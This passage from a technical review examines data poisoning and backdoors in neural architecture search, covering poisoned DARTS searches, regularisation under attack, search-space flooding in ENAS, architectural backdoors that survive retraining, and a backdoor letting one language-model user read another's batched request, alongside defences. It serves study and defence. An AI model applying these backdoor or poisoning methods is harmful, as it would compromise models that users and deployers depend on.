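Coalson and colleagues attribute the failure of the crafted poisons partly to poor transfer. The poisons are tailored to the weights of the networks used to craft them, so they lose their effect on the victim's network, which has different weights. Random cropping and flipping during the search can weaken them further.

The attack also has to overcome the clean data. A targeted poison, such as MetaPoison's altered dog photos, only has to change the answer for one photo. A poison against the search has to make useful operations look harmful, even though the clean images are evidence that they are useful. Even in the test with the most poison, clean images outnumber poisoned ones nine to one.

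Label flips avoid this conflict because they don't aim for any particular architecture. They give similar images contradictory labels, which makes the whole task less certain. The researchers suggest that DARTS may then prefer skip connections because these are less likely to add to the error. The worst architecture from the label-flip runs had one convolution and otherwise only skip connections, which fits this explanation. Even the worst architectures from the crafted-poison and noise runs had three to five convolutions. The researchers did not test the explanation separately.

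The team chose clean-label poisons so that people checking the data would not notice them, but only the dirty-label attack worked, and its poisons are easier to notice.

The 2024 experiments covered one search method and one dataset. The peer-reviewed version of December 2025, also titled *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to four search methods, four attacks and a second dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy still fell only slightly, even with large amounts of poison. However, some of these search methods are expected to raise accuracy by only a few percentage points, and poisoning could remove much of that gain.

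In the 2025 tests, searches that train networks as they go were the least robust, because they rely on the data. Searches that rate architectures without training them were the most robust, but their choices performed about as well as random ones, so a user would gain robustness by giving up most of the benefit of searching. Some searches found better architectures when they used unrelated data such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This suggests that the choice of architecture depends only loosely on the details of the images, which may also help explain why small pixel changes had so little effect. The same four researchers carried out both rounds of tests, so the 2025 results extend the earlier ones but do not independently replicate them.

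Random label flips resemble the ordinary mistakes in many datasets, so defences against such mistakes may help here. According to *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026), earlier researchers changed the loss that guides an architecture search to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. An attacker can also avoid the problem of weak poisons by tampering with the search options. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) points out that this requires no access to the training data.

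### When the search also sets the regularisation

Many AutoML tools tune a model's settings as well as its structure, and one of these settings can reduce the harm from poison. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from bending to fit a few unusual examples. The most common form, called L2, adds the squared weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{trn}}(\theta) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

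The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. If it is too low, a few poisoned examples can have a large influence. If it is too high, the model learns too little from the clean examples.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, illustrate this with logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight line. They trained it on 16 points from each class plus one poisoned point. A well-placed poisoned point moved the line a long way without regularisation, but only slightly when the regularisation strength $\lambda$ was near 3. When they chose $\lambda$ again for each position of the poisoned point, the best value was highest where the point could do the most harm.

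Earlier studies of poisoning had usually kept $\lambda$ fixed, but a search would choose it again after the data changed. The researchers therefore described the attack as a contest over the validation loss. In the notation used earlier, with $P$ for the poisoned examples:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{P} \; L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{trn} \cup P}(\theta, \lambda)$$

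The victim chooses $\lambda$ to lower the validation loss, and the attacker chooses $P$ to raise it. The attacker knows the training data, the model and the validation examples, but cannot alter the validation set. The researchers call this much knowledge unrealistic in most cases, but assume it to study the worst case.

The procedure solves the problem approximately. It trains the model for between 140 and 800 steps, then works backwards through those steps to calculate how a small change in each poisoned pixel, or in $\lambda$, would have affected the validation loss. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss and $\lambda$ to lower it, and repeats. A batch of 350 poisoned CIFAR-10 images contains 1,075,200 adjustable values, far too many to try one by one. The procedure can miss the strongest possible poison, so the true worst case may be somewhat worse than the results show.

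The 2023 tests used three image classification problems with two classes each: handwritten 0s and 8s, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Each problem had 5,000 training images and a clean validation set of 500 images (1,000 for aeroplanes and frogs). Poisoned images replaced 0% to 35% of the training images, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. For logistic regression, they compared four ways of setting $\lambda$.

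| How the victim sets $\lambda$ | Test error without an attack | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Low | Rises sharply |
| Chosen on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher, because the model learns too little | Rises moderately |
| Chosen again with the clean validation set | Low | Rises moderately |

Choosing $\lambda$ again therefore gave most of the protection of a very high value without its loss of performance on clean data. As the share of poisoned data grew, the chosen $\lambda$ rose and then levelled off, so the penalty could compensate only up to a point.

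By the standard set out earlier, the harm that comes through the search is negative here. The poison leads the search to choose a more strongly regularised model, $c_P$, which the poison damages less than it would damage $c_0$, the model the search would have picked from clean data. The comparison is approximate because the researchers crafted a separate poison for each way of setting $\lambda$.

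Small neural networks with two hidden layers showed the same pattern, and regularisation helped them even more than it helped logistic regression. The researchers also let the search set a separate $\lambda$ for each layer. The values for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests that the poison affected those layers more, but the test errors were very similar to those with a single $\lambda$.

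In an earlier preprint, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 512 training images and 171 clean validation images. With almost no regularisation, 16.6% poison raised the test error to 12%. When the search set the regularisation, the error rose moderately and levelled off once poison reached about 10%.

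### What a trusted validation set contributes

This protection requires a trusted validation set that the attacker cannot alter. The search raises $\lambda$ because models that fit the poison do badly on the trusted examples. If the validation set contained the same kind of poison, those models could score well, and the search might not raise $\lambda$. The researchers did not test an attacker who could change both the training and validation sets.

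They explain that cross-validation is no substitute because it repeatedly divides one dataset into training and validation parts, so poison in the dataset ends up in both. The shop has a similar problem when it draws its validation photos at random from sellers' uploads. Its employees could instead photograph and label 1,000 products and store those photos separately. That would also prevent the relabelling attack, as long as no attacker could edit the labels afterwards.

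The trusted validation set can be fairly small. In the main tests it was a tenth or a fifth the size of the training set, while the shop's 1,000 photos would be only a fiftieth. A larger set did not always help. When the search set the regularisation, smaller validation sets gave lower test errors for the digits and the clothes, but larger ones were better for aeroplanes and frogs. One likely reason is that the attacker in these tests could see the validation set, and a larger set made it easier to craft poison that also worked on new images. Keeping the trusted photos secret may therefore help too, although the study did not compare secret sets with known ones.

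A trusted validation set helps only against poison that lowers the model's score on that set, so it offers little protection from targeted poisons and backdoors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work.

How often the search runs also matters. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) advises organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust such settings regularly. The shop's weekly search would do this automatically. A company that searches once and reuses the winning settings for each retraining would keep a $\lambda$ that suited the original data, which is close to the case in the second row of the table above.

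### Feature selection and guided searches

Some AutoML pipelines, including the streaming one that Nwokoye and colleagues tested, also choose which features (columns of the data) the model uses. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues reported that an attacker could completely control which features a linear model selected and raise its error significantly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider that result too pessimistic because Xiao's team kept the regularisation fixed.

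To measure the effect themselves, they ranked the features by the size of their weights and compared the top of the ranking before and after poisoning. They used an index that corrects for overlap by chance:

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Here $d$ is the total number of features, $k$ is the number selected each time, and $r$ is the number that appear in both selections. Identical selections score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The digit images have 784 pixels, so if 40 of the top 80 were still selected after poisoning, the index would be 0.44. Two unrelated selections of 80 pixels would share about eight by chance.

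The index fell as the share of poison rose in all three datasets, although the researchers had not designed the attack to change which features were selected. Strong regularisation kept the selection more stable. When the search set $\lambda$, stability was generally between the levels seen with strong regularisation and with none, because the search minimises error and ignores which features it uses. A pipeline could therefore keep its accuracy fairly well under attack and still start to rely on less relevant features.

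Bayesian optimisation, another common way to tune settings, builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to decide what to try next. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention it as an alternative that needs more computation than their gradient method, but they did not test it. Their results may not apply to it, because misleading early scores could affect which settings the search tries as well as how it ranks them at the end.

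## Can an attacker add harmful options to the search space?

An attacker who can edit the list of options, or contribute to a library that supplies them, can add harmful ones. In 2021 experiments on one search method, adding useless operations ruined the networks that the search produced, but it also raised the validation error, so a simple accuracy check would have caught the problem. An architectural backdoor is more dangerous because it makes a network misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, so the network can still score well.

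### How ENAS chooses a network

The 2021 experiments attacked Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), which Pham, Guan and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018). Earlier methods trained each candidate network separately and discarded its weights after scoring it. ENAS keeps one large pool of weights that all candidates share, which cut the computing time for a search by a factor of more than 1,000.

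A small neural network called the controller designs the candidates one layer at a time. For each layer, it picks an operation from the search space and decides which earlier layers to connect. The search alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. To train the shared weights, it uses the training images and candidates that the controller proposes. To train the controller, it keeps the shared weights fixed, scores candidates on small batches of validation images and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring designs more likely. At the end, ENAS draws several candidates, scores each on a single batch and retrains the best one from scratch.

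With six operations and 12 layers, the search space contained about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ networks. The search took about seven hours on one graphics processor and found a network with 4.23% error on CIFAR-10. A network that Pham and colleagues drew at random had 5.86% error.

### Flooding the search space with useless operations

Adding a single useless operation may achieve little, because the controller gradually learns to avoid it. In *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, Wu, Saxena and Jain therefore listed the same bad operations many times. At the start of a search the controller has almost no preferences, so every entry on the list is about equally likely. Let $\hat{S}$ be the set of original operations and $P$ the set of bad ones, and suppose that each bad operation appears $q$ times. The chances of drawing a particular original operation or a particular bad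 one are then

$$\Pr[\text{original}] = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}| + q|P|} \qquad \Pr[\text{bad}] = \frac{q}{|\hat{S}| + q|P|}$$

With five original operations and one bad operation listed six times, the list has 11 entries. The controller's first draw is the bad operation with probability 6/11, or about 55%, and each original operation with probability 1/11. If the bad operation is listed 300 times, its probability rises to 300/305, or about 98%, and about 82% of the first 12-layer candidates would contain only that operation. These figures apply only to the start of the search, before the controller has learned anything.

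The paper's version of the formula has a notational slip. Its denominator uses $S$, which the paper defines as the search space after poisoning, so it counts the bad operation one time too many. With six copies, the probabilities would add up to 11/12 instead of 1. The number of original operations is also uncertain. The paper lists five, but its experiments searched for whole networks, for which Pham and colleagues used six. With six original operations, the two probabilities become 50% and 98%, so the conclusion stays the same.

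The team tested three kinds of bad operation on CIFAR-10, along with a mixed set containing all three. The identity operation passes data on unchanged. Transposed convolutions roughly reverse the effect of ordinary ones. Dropout replaces randomly chosen values with zero. A moderate amount helps prevent memorisation, but here it removed 90% of the values. The table shows some of the results.

| Added operations | Entries added | Validation error | Test error |
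|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.53% | 25.33% |
| Identity | 6 | 22.32% | 27.28% |
| Identity | 300 | 72.60% | 69.19% |
| Transposed convolutions | 2 | 20.95% | 24.25% |
| Transposed convolutions | 100 | 68.63% | 65.41% |
| Dropout | 36 | 48.17% | 50.61% |
| Dropout | 120 | 73.63% | 73.70% |
| Dropout | 300 | 83.69% | 82.07% |
| Mixed set, each listed 20 times | 80 | 69.05% | 65.55% |
| Mixed set, each listed 50 times | 200 | 68.35% | 64.64% |

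Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so the network from the search with 300 dropout entries was only slightly better than chance. Wu and his co-authors conclude that mixing bad operations works better than repeating one. The mixed set needed far fewer entries than the identity operation for a similar effect. But the comparison with dropout is less clear, because 80 dropout entries would probably have produced an error close to the mixed result, between the 50.61% for 36 entries and the 73.70% for 120.

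Even without an attack, the test error was 25.33%, about six times what Pham and colleagues reported. This is probably because the 2021 team measured networks that still used the shared weights and had not been retrained from scratch. Retraining might reduce some of the damage, but it could do little for a network made almost entirely of dropout.

Wu and his co-authors blame weight sharing for the controller's failure to avoid the bad operations. Good and bad candidates share the same weights, so a candidate's score is a poor guide to how well it would do with its own weights. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) makes a similar criticism of ENAS, and adds that its two alternating phases aren't guaranteed to reach a stable result. The online shop's search doesn't have this weakness because it trains all 200 candidates separately. Adding 300 useless candidates would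 slow the weekly rebuild, but the best of the original 200 would still win.

### Two operations instead of 300

The same three researchers later described 300 extra entries as "unreasonable". *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2021) reduced the number to two. These were dropout that erases every value and a convolution stretched so widely that eight of its nine sampling points fall outside a CIFAR-10 image. Adding both to the search space raised the test error from 19.8% to 90.0%.

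A network that gives every image the same label has an error of exactly 90%. Saxena and colleagues mention that the erasing dropout can produce invalid numbers, and one invalid number could spread through the shared weights and ruin every candidate. The attack may therefore have corrupted the search's calculations instead of misleading the controller. Six copies of the erasing dropout alone raised the error to only 37.60%, and six copies of the stretched convolution alone to 42.87%. Saxena and colleagues did not investigate why the pair did so much more damage.

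### Why an accuracy check stops these attacks

Suppose the shop refuses to deploy a network whose validation accuracy is more than five percentage points below the previous week's. In the first ENAS study, with the clean search as the baseline, this rule would reject the networks from 14 of the 16 poisoned search spaces. The other two spaces, one with six identity entries and one with two transposed convolutions, changed the test error by less than two points. The rule would also reject the two-operation attack's network, which had a validation error of 90.1%.

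An attacker could still delay updates, because the shop would have to keep its old network until someone repaired the list. Checking the list for duplicates would expose the 300-entry version before the search began. Both studies tested only ENAS, and no repeat on a current AutoML tool appears to have been published.

### A trigger response that survives retraining

An architectural backdoor can pass an accuracy check. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built one by adding a detector and a direct connection from the input image to a late layer. In simplified form, the network computes

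$$f(x) = g_\theta\big(h_\theta(x) + d(x)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ stands for the early layers, $g_\theta$ for the final layers and $\theta$ for their trained weights. The detector $d$ is a calculation with no adjustable weights. Its output is close to zero for an ordinary image and very large for an image with the trigger, a small black-and-white checkerboard in one corner.

Retraining changes $\theta$ but not the detector $d$. On clean images $d(x)$ is almost zero, so the network trains like an ordinary one and $d$ adds no error for gradient descent to correct. On an image with the checkerboard trigger, $d(x)$ overwhelms the output of the early layers, whatever weights the victim's training produced. The detector has to take the original image as input because the attacker can't predict how the victim's trained layers will transform the checkerboard.

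The detector must also stay inactive on clean images. If it responded to many of them, it would cause errors during training, and the other weights could learn to cancel its effect. The first version detected a white square, so an ordinary white area could activate it. The researchers changed the trigger to a checkerboard because few ordinary images have black and white pixels so close together.

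They compared the method with two backdoors, one planted through poisoned training data and one made by editing a trained network's weights. For each attack, they trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the one with the strongest effect among those with at least 75% accuracy. An attacker could make the same selection before publishing a model.

| Backdoor | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | Effect after retraining from scratch |
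|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | None |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Disappeared |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Disappeared |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remained |

In the retraining test, all the weights were replaced with random ones and the networks were trained on photos of 12 celebrities. The trigger then had no special effect on the networks that had carried the other two backdoors, but it reduced the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. In one example, this network labelled every photo containing the trigger as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy on clean photos.

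In another test, the victim took a network trained on German traffic signs and trained it further on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The backdoor made by editing weights disappeared after one pass through the data, and the one made by poisoning data faded slowly, but the one built into the architecture remained.

An attacker using this design cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the detector disturbs all the outputs in the same way. In the shop, the attacker could get a photo of a counterfeit charger misfiled but couldn't direct it to the category for approved electronics. Bober-Irizar's team suggested that less symmetrical structures or several triggers could allow targeted attacks.

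### Would a search select such a block?

The ENAS attacks worked by making bad operations common, but a search can also select a block with a backdoor because it scores well. In the CIFAR-10 test, the network with the backdoor scored 1.2 percentage points below the clean one, equivalent to 12 of the shop's 1,000 photos. A candidate's score can vary by about that much by chance. An attacker could also add the block to a design that is already strong, or hide it in a component that many candidates use.

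*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes this risk for users who let NAS combine architectures from several sources. The risk follows from how the search works, but its size is unknown because no experiment described here measured how often a search chooses such a block when it is planted among ordinary options.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to make DARTS build a backdoor from its existing options by changing the search to favour designs whose loss rises when the trigger is present. On MNIST, the modified search found designs with a measurable response to the trigger, but it was too small to change the predictions much. The response also disappeared within a few passes of further training, except when the trigger used impossible values such as negative pixels. The team believes this happened because the options in DARTS are too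 simple to form a reliable detector. An attacker who wanted this kind of backdoor would therefore have to supply the harmful block.

### EVAS: a search for networks that are easy to fool

EVAS uses only ordinary operations, with no component built specifically to detect a trigger. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of *The Dark Side of AutoML*, assumes that the attacker runs a search, finds a vulnerable design and publishes it for others to use. The victim then trains the design on clean data. The attacker uses a trigger generator, a second neural network that adds a different pattern to each image to push the victim's model towards a chosen label.

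Testing every design directly would mean training the network and then a generator for it. EVAS saves this effort by connecting a generator to an untrained network and estimating how easily the generator would learn. Let $g(x;\vartheta)$ be the altered image, where $\vartheta$ stands for the generator's adjustable numbers, and let $f$ be the network with random weights $\theta$. The score $\kappa$ comes from

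$$J = \frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}\big[JJ^{\top}\big], \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\lambda_{\min}(K)}$$

The matrix $J$ shows how much each of the network's outputs would move if the generator changed slightly. $K$, known as a neural tangent kernel, averages $JJ^{\top}$ over many images and random sets of weights. Its eigenvalues, $\lambda$, indicate how quickly training can move the outputs in different directions. When $\kappa$ is low, these speeds are similar, so the generator should learn easily. Averaging over random weights matters because the attacker doesn't know which weights the victim's training will produce.

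Pang's team checked the score $\kappa$ on 900 random designs. Designs with a low score tended to be much easier to attack, while the score had little connection with accuracy. EVAS then repeatedly altered the best designs it had found, in a search space of 15,625 combinations (five possible operations on each of six connections).

The team compared one design from this search with ResNet18, a standard human-designed network, and with two random designs. Attack success is the share of altered images that received the attacker's label. For the retraining test, the team retrained each network from new random weights and reused the old generator.

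| Network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Success after retraining, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Success after retraining, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS design | 94.26% | 81.51% | 64.57% | 60.97% | 49.47% |
| ResNet18 | 96.10% | 59.73% | 31.15% | 53.53% | 44.39% |
| Random design I | 91.91% | 53.21% | 39.72% | 42.41% | 35.80% |
| Random design II | 92.05% | 47.04% | 45.02% | 47.17% | 39.24% |

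The EVAS design was the easiest to attack in every test, but much of its vulnerability is not specific to it. The attack succeeded 59.73% of the time on ResNet18, which nobody had designed to be vulnerable. If the victim would otherwise have used ResNet18, choosing the EVAS design raises the attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points, or 33 points after retraining. The attack is also more like an ordinary adversarial attack, which adds a small pattern to an image to fool a normal network, than a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

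The vulnerability depends on small details of the design. Pang's team tested 32 variants that differed only in the size of the convolutions on five connections. Attack success ranged from 48.46% to 87.05%, and only two variants exceeded 70%. Changing one convolution in the most vulnerable variant reduced success from 87.05% to 53.97%. The team suspects that certain combinations create "shortcuts" for recognising trigger patterns, but did not establish the cause.

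An accuracy-based search might not choose the EVAS design. If the CIFAR-10 results carried over, the design would classify about 18 fewer of 1,000 photos correctly than ResNet18, although it would beat both random designs. In the 2022 paper, the attacker runs a separate search and publishes the result. The experiments therefore do not show what would happen if someone tampered with the victim's own scoring rule, although Childress and colleagues describe EVAS as an attack that adds a malicious reward to a search.

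A small amount of poisoned data makes the attack much stronger. Adding altered images that made up 0.01% of the data for further training raised the attack's success rate to about 100% and left accuracy unchanged. In the shop's training set, 0.01% would be five photos.

The team also tested three standard defences:

- Neural Cleanse, which looks for one small pattern that sends many images to the same label, found nothing suspicious on any of three datasets.
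- STRIP, which blends incoming images with clean ones to see whether a trigger still dominates the answer, did no better than guessing.
- Fine-Pruning, which removes rarely used parts of a network and trains it further, reduced success on CIFAR-10 only from 81.51% to 72.56%.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both expect one trigger to work on many images, while EVAS makes a new one for each image.

### Later architectural backdoors

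Later work removed some of the original design's limits. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) calls the first architectural backdoors relatively weak because they recognised only checkerboards and worked in small vision networks. It credits *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) with a method for building backdoors that respond to arbitrary triggers.

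Childress and colleagues report that one of these backdoors still succeeded 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean ImageNet data. A backdoor from poisoned training data succeeded less than 2% of the time after the same retraining. This is stronger evidence than the 2022 tests, which used much smaller and less varied datasets.

The 2025 paper on data stealing applied the idea to language models. A server often processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time, and should keep them separate. A backdoor in the model's structure can break that separation and let one user read or change the answer to another user's request. The damage is then not limited to wrong answers on the attacker's own inputs, and an accuracy test on separate examples would not reveal it.

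### Checking the structure

A defender has to inspect a model's structure to find an architectural backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that their backdoor needs a path with no trainable weights from the input to the output. A pipeline could automatically reject any candidate with such a path. It could also calculate the range of values each component can produce and look for components whose output always stays within the same fixed limits.

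Childress and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted record of the intended architecture and comparing the finished model with it. They advise repeating the comparison after export, when software converts the model to its deployment format, because a compromised conversion tool can add a hidden branch to a clean design. For the shop, this means checking every block before it enters the search space, then checking that the deployed network contains only those blocks.

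These comparisons work best when the harmful part looks unusual. They would probably miss an EVAS design, which consists entirely of standard operations, and can also miss a trigger response spread over several layers. Childress and colleagues suggest combining the comparisons with tests that search for inputs that abruptly change the output. Current methods can prove mathematically that a small network has no trigger within a limited range of inputs, but they can't handle large models.

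If a check finds a harmful branch, the defender can remove it and retest the accuracy. According to the survey, Bober-Irizar's team reduced attack success from 100% to 2% this way, but the 2022 preprint does not contain that result. Removal is harder when the branch shares parts with the normal network, because cutting it may lower accuracy.

### Warnings about public models

Scanners have flagged possible architectural backdoors in models that anyone can download. *4M Models Scanned* (2025) covers the security company Protect AI's scans of Hugging Face, a large public collection of models. By April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. These totals cover every kind of problem, including files that might run harmful code when opened, and the report gives no separate figure for architectural backdoors.

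The survey is inconsistent about what the scanner's warnings prove. In one place, Childress and colleagues call the findings the first confirmed cases outside a laboratory. Elsewhere, they treat the flagged branches as suspicious but unconfirmed because no public analysis has shown that the branches respond to a trigger. The cautious reading fits the evidence better, since an unusual branch can have a legitimate purpose.

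Such warnings still appear on models from well-known organisations. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, a scan result from July 2026, marks a model published under Nvidia's account as "Suspicious" because of a possible architectural backdoor. The page doesn't identify a trigger or give an example of harmful behaviour. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* advises users who receive this kind of warning to examine a diagram of the model's structure or, if they can't, to contact the model's creator.

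## Does searching for accuracy alone favour models that are easier to attack?

In the main study comparing them, by Pang and colleagues, networks from architecture search were easier to attack than hand-designed ones. The researchers suspect this is because the searches select networks that learn quickly, which is not the same as selecting for accuracy, but their evidence for this is incomplete. A search can also score networks on resistance to backdoors, and in a 2023 test this made several models harder to poison but slightly less accurate.

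### Ten search methods and seven hand-designed networks

Pang and colleagues released *On the Security Risks of AutoML* as a preprint in 2021 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022. They tested ten networks produced by automated methods and seven designed by hand. Nine of the automated networks came from AmoebaNet, DARTS, DrNAS, ENAS, NASNet, PC-DARTS, PDARTS, SGAS and SNAS, and the tenth was drawn at random from the search space. The hand-designed networks were BiT, DenseNet, DLA, ResNet, ResNext, VGG and WideResNet. The team trained all 17 with the same settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 60 classes, then tried five kinds of attack.

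| Attack | What the attacker does | Result for the searched networks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Slightly alters an input after training to cause an error | Over 75% success on CIFAR-10 when aiming for the least likely label, and over 90% for the second most likely |
| Poisoning | Gives up to 40% of the training images random wrong labels | With 20% relabelled on CIFAR-100, they lost about 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed networks |
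| Backdoor | Tunes a trigger to the network and trains the network to respond to it | Close to 100% success on most of them on CIFAR-10, with less than 3 points of accuracy lost |
| Functionality stealing | Trains a copy on the network's answers | The copies matched them more closely |
| Membership inference | Works out whether an example was in the training set | Easier on CIFAR-100, where attacks on the hand-designed networks did little better than guessing |

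The poisoning gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. Both groups averaged between 79% and 80% on clean CIFAR-100 data after full training, so higher clean accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap. But the poisoning test trained the networks for only 50 passes through the data, compared with 600 in the main set-up. A network that learns quickly would memorise more of the wrong labels in those 50 passes, and slower networks might catch up with more time.

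The backdoor result applies less to an attacker who can only upload photos. The attack, TrojanNN, tunes its trigger to particular neurons, so the attacker needs access to the network itself.

### Why fast learners might be easier to attack

Pang and colleagues propose this chain of causes:

1. Training every candidate fully would cost too much, so most architecture searches score candidates early, as DARTS does after a single training step.
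2. Early scores favour networks that improve quickly.
3. Networks that improve quickly tend to have smooth loss surfaces and gradients that vary little from one example to the next.
4. Both properties also help an attacker.

A loss surface shows how the loss changes as the weights change. On a smooth surface the gradient changes slowly, so the direction that lowers the loss now will still lower it a little further on. In symbols, a smaller constant $M$ means a smoother surface:

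$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta') \rVert \le M \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

The variation between examples is the gradient variance. If $g$ is the gradient from a random example or batch, then

$$\text{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g - \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2\big]$$

When gradient variance is low, a small batch gives a reliable estimate of the gradient direction for the whole dataset. Before training, the searched networks had less than a hundredth of the gradient variance of the hand-designed networks. The searched networks' variance rose during training, while the hand-designed networks' variance changed little. The team also plotted the loss around trained networks and found flatter surfaces for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet.

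An evasion attack follows the gradient to find a small change that causes an error, so a smooth surface makes its steps more dependable. With poisoned data, the danger is that a network that fits its training set easily will also fit the wrong labels. Pang and colleagues support this with a bound on how far training ends from its best result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{\text{out}}) - L(\theta^*)\big] \le \frac{\lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_t \eta_t^2}{\sum_t (2\eta_t - M\eta_t^2)}$$

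Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ the optimum, $\theta_{\text{out}}$ the weights that training produces, $\eta_t$ the size of step $t$ and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the gradient variance. Lower $M$ and $\sigma$ make the right-hand side smaller, which suggests a closer fit to the clean and poisoned examples together.

### Does the evidence support this cause?

The random designs are the best control in the study because they come from the same search space but were not chosen to favour networks that learn quickly. In the backdoor test, the searched networks had similar results, while the random designs differed. This suggests that the weakness comes from the selection rather than the search space.

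The mathematics is less convincing. The bound is only an upper limit, so a smaller bound for one network doesn't prove a closer fit. It also can't hold for neural networks in general, because their loss surfaces have many valleys and training can get stuck in a poor one however many steps it takes. Another theorem in the preprint is meant to show that smoothness in the weights implies smoothness in the inputs. Its proof requires that if the squares of $n$ weights add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, but in that case the absolute values always add up to at least 1. The measurements don't depend on this proof, because the team measured smoothness around the inputs directly.

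A more direct test is to change the suspected features and attack the network again. Pang and colleagues had noticed that searched networks tend to have wide, shallow cells with many skip connections. They made variants of the DARTS design, one with a deeper cell, one with convolutions in place of the skip connections, and one with both changes. In the table, a membership score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

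| Design | Evasion success, second most likely label | Evasion success, least likely label | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Both | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

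Together, the two changes reduced the success of evasion and backdoor attacks, although the backdoor still worked on 84.2% of inputs. But the changes, especially the deeper cell, made the networks more vulnerable to poisoning. If wrong labels did so much damage mainly because the networks are easy to train, a network that is harder to train should have lost less accuracy. The team attributes the greater vulnerability to deeper networks also having more trouble learning from the clean examples. That is plausible, but it means the proposed cause doesn't predict what happens under poisoning, the attack that matters most here.

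The remedies have other drawbacks. Training each candidate for five steps instead of one before scoring it can produce deeper cells, but it lengthens the search. After the search, the team also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered inputs correctly. This brought DARTS to about the level of the hand-designed networks, but DrNAS still did worse on both accuracy and robustness.

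If early scoring is the cause, the online shop's search should largely avoid the problem, because it trains all 200 candidates fully before comparing them. Selecting for accuracy alone would then neither favour vulnerable designs nor rule them out. The shop could still pick one by chance, or pick one that an attacker had deliberately searched for, as Pang and colleagues did with EVAS, and planted among the candidates.

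### How this fits with DARTS's resistance to poison

Coalson and colleagues found that clean-label poison barely affected the quality of the architectures DARTS chose. This is compatible with the finding that DARTS networks are easy to attack, because the two studies put the poison in different places.

| Study | Data during the search | Data during final training | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
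| Pang and colleagues | Clean | Poisoned, in the poisoning test | How much damage an attack does to a finished design |
| Coalson and colleagues | Poisoned | Clean | Whether poison makes the search choose a worse design |

DARTS could choose the same kind of design whether or not someone poisons the search, and that design could still be easy to attack afterwards. In the notation used earlier, $c_P$ would be close to $c_0$, but the harm $H(c_0)$ would already be higher than for a hand-designed network. The search would then add to the damage even though the attacker didn't influence it, so this isn't auto-poisoning.

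In the shop, poisoned photos would reach both the search and the final training. Neither study tested this combination. The two effects might reinforce each other, because wrong labels seemed to push DARTS towards skip connections, which Pang's team associates with vulnerability. But replacing the skip connections lowered backdoor success by only about one percentage point, so any such effect on backdoors may be small.

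### Later comparisons of architectures

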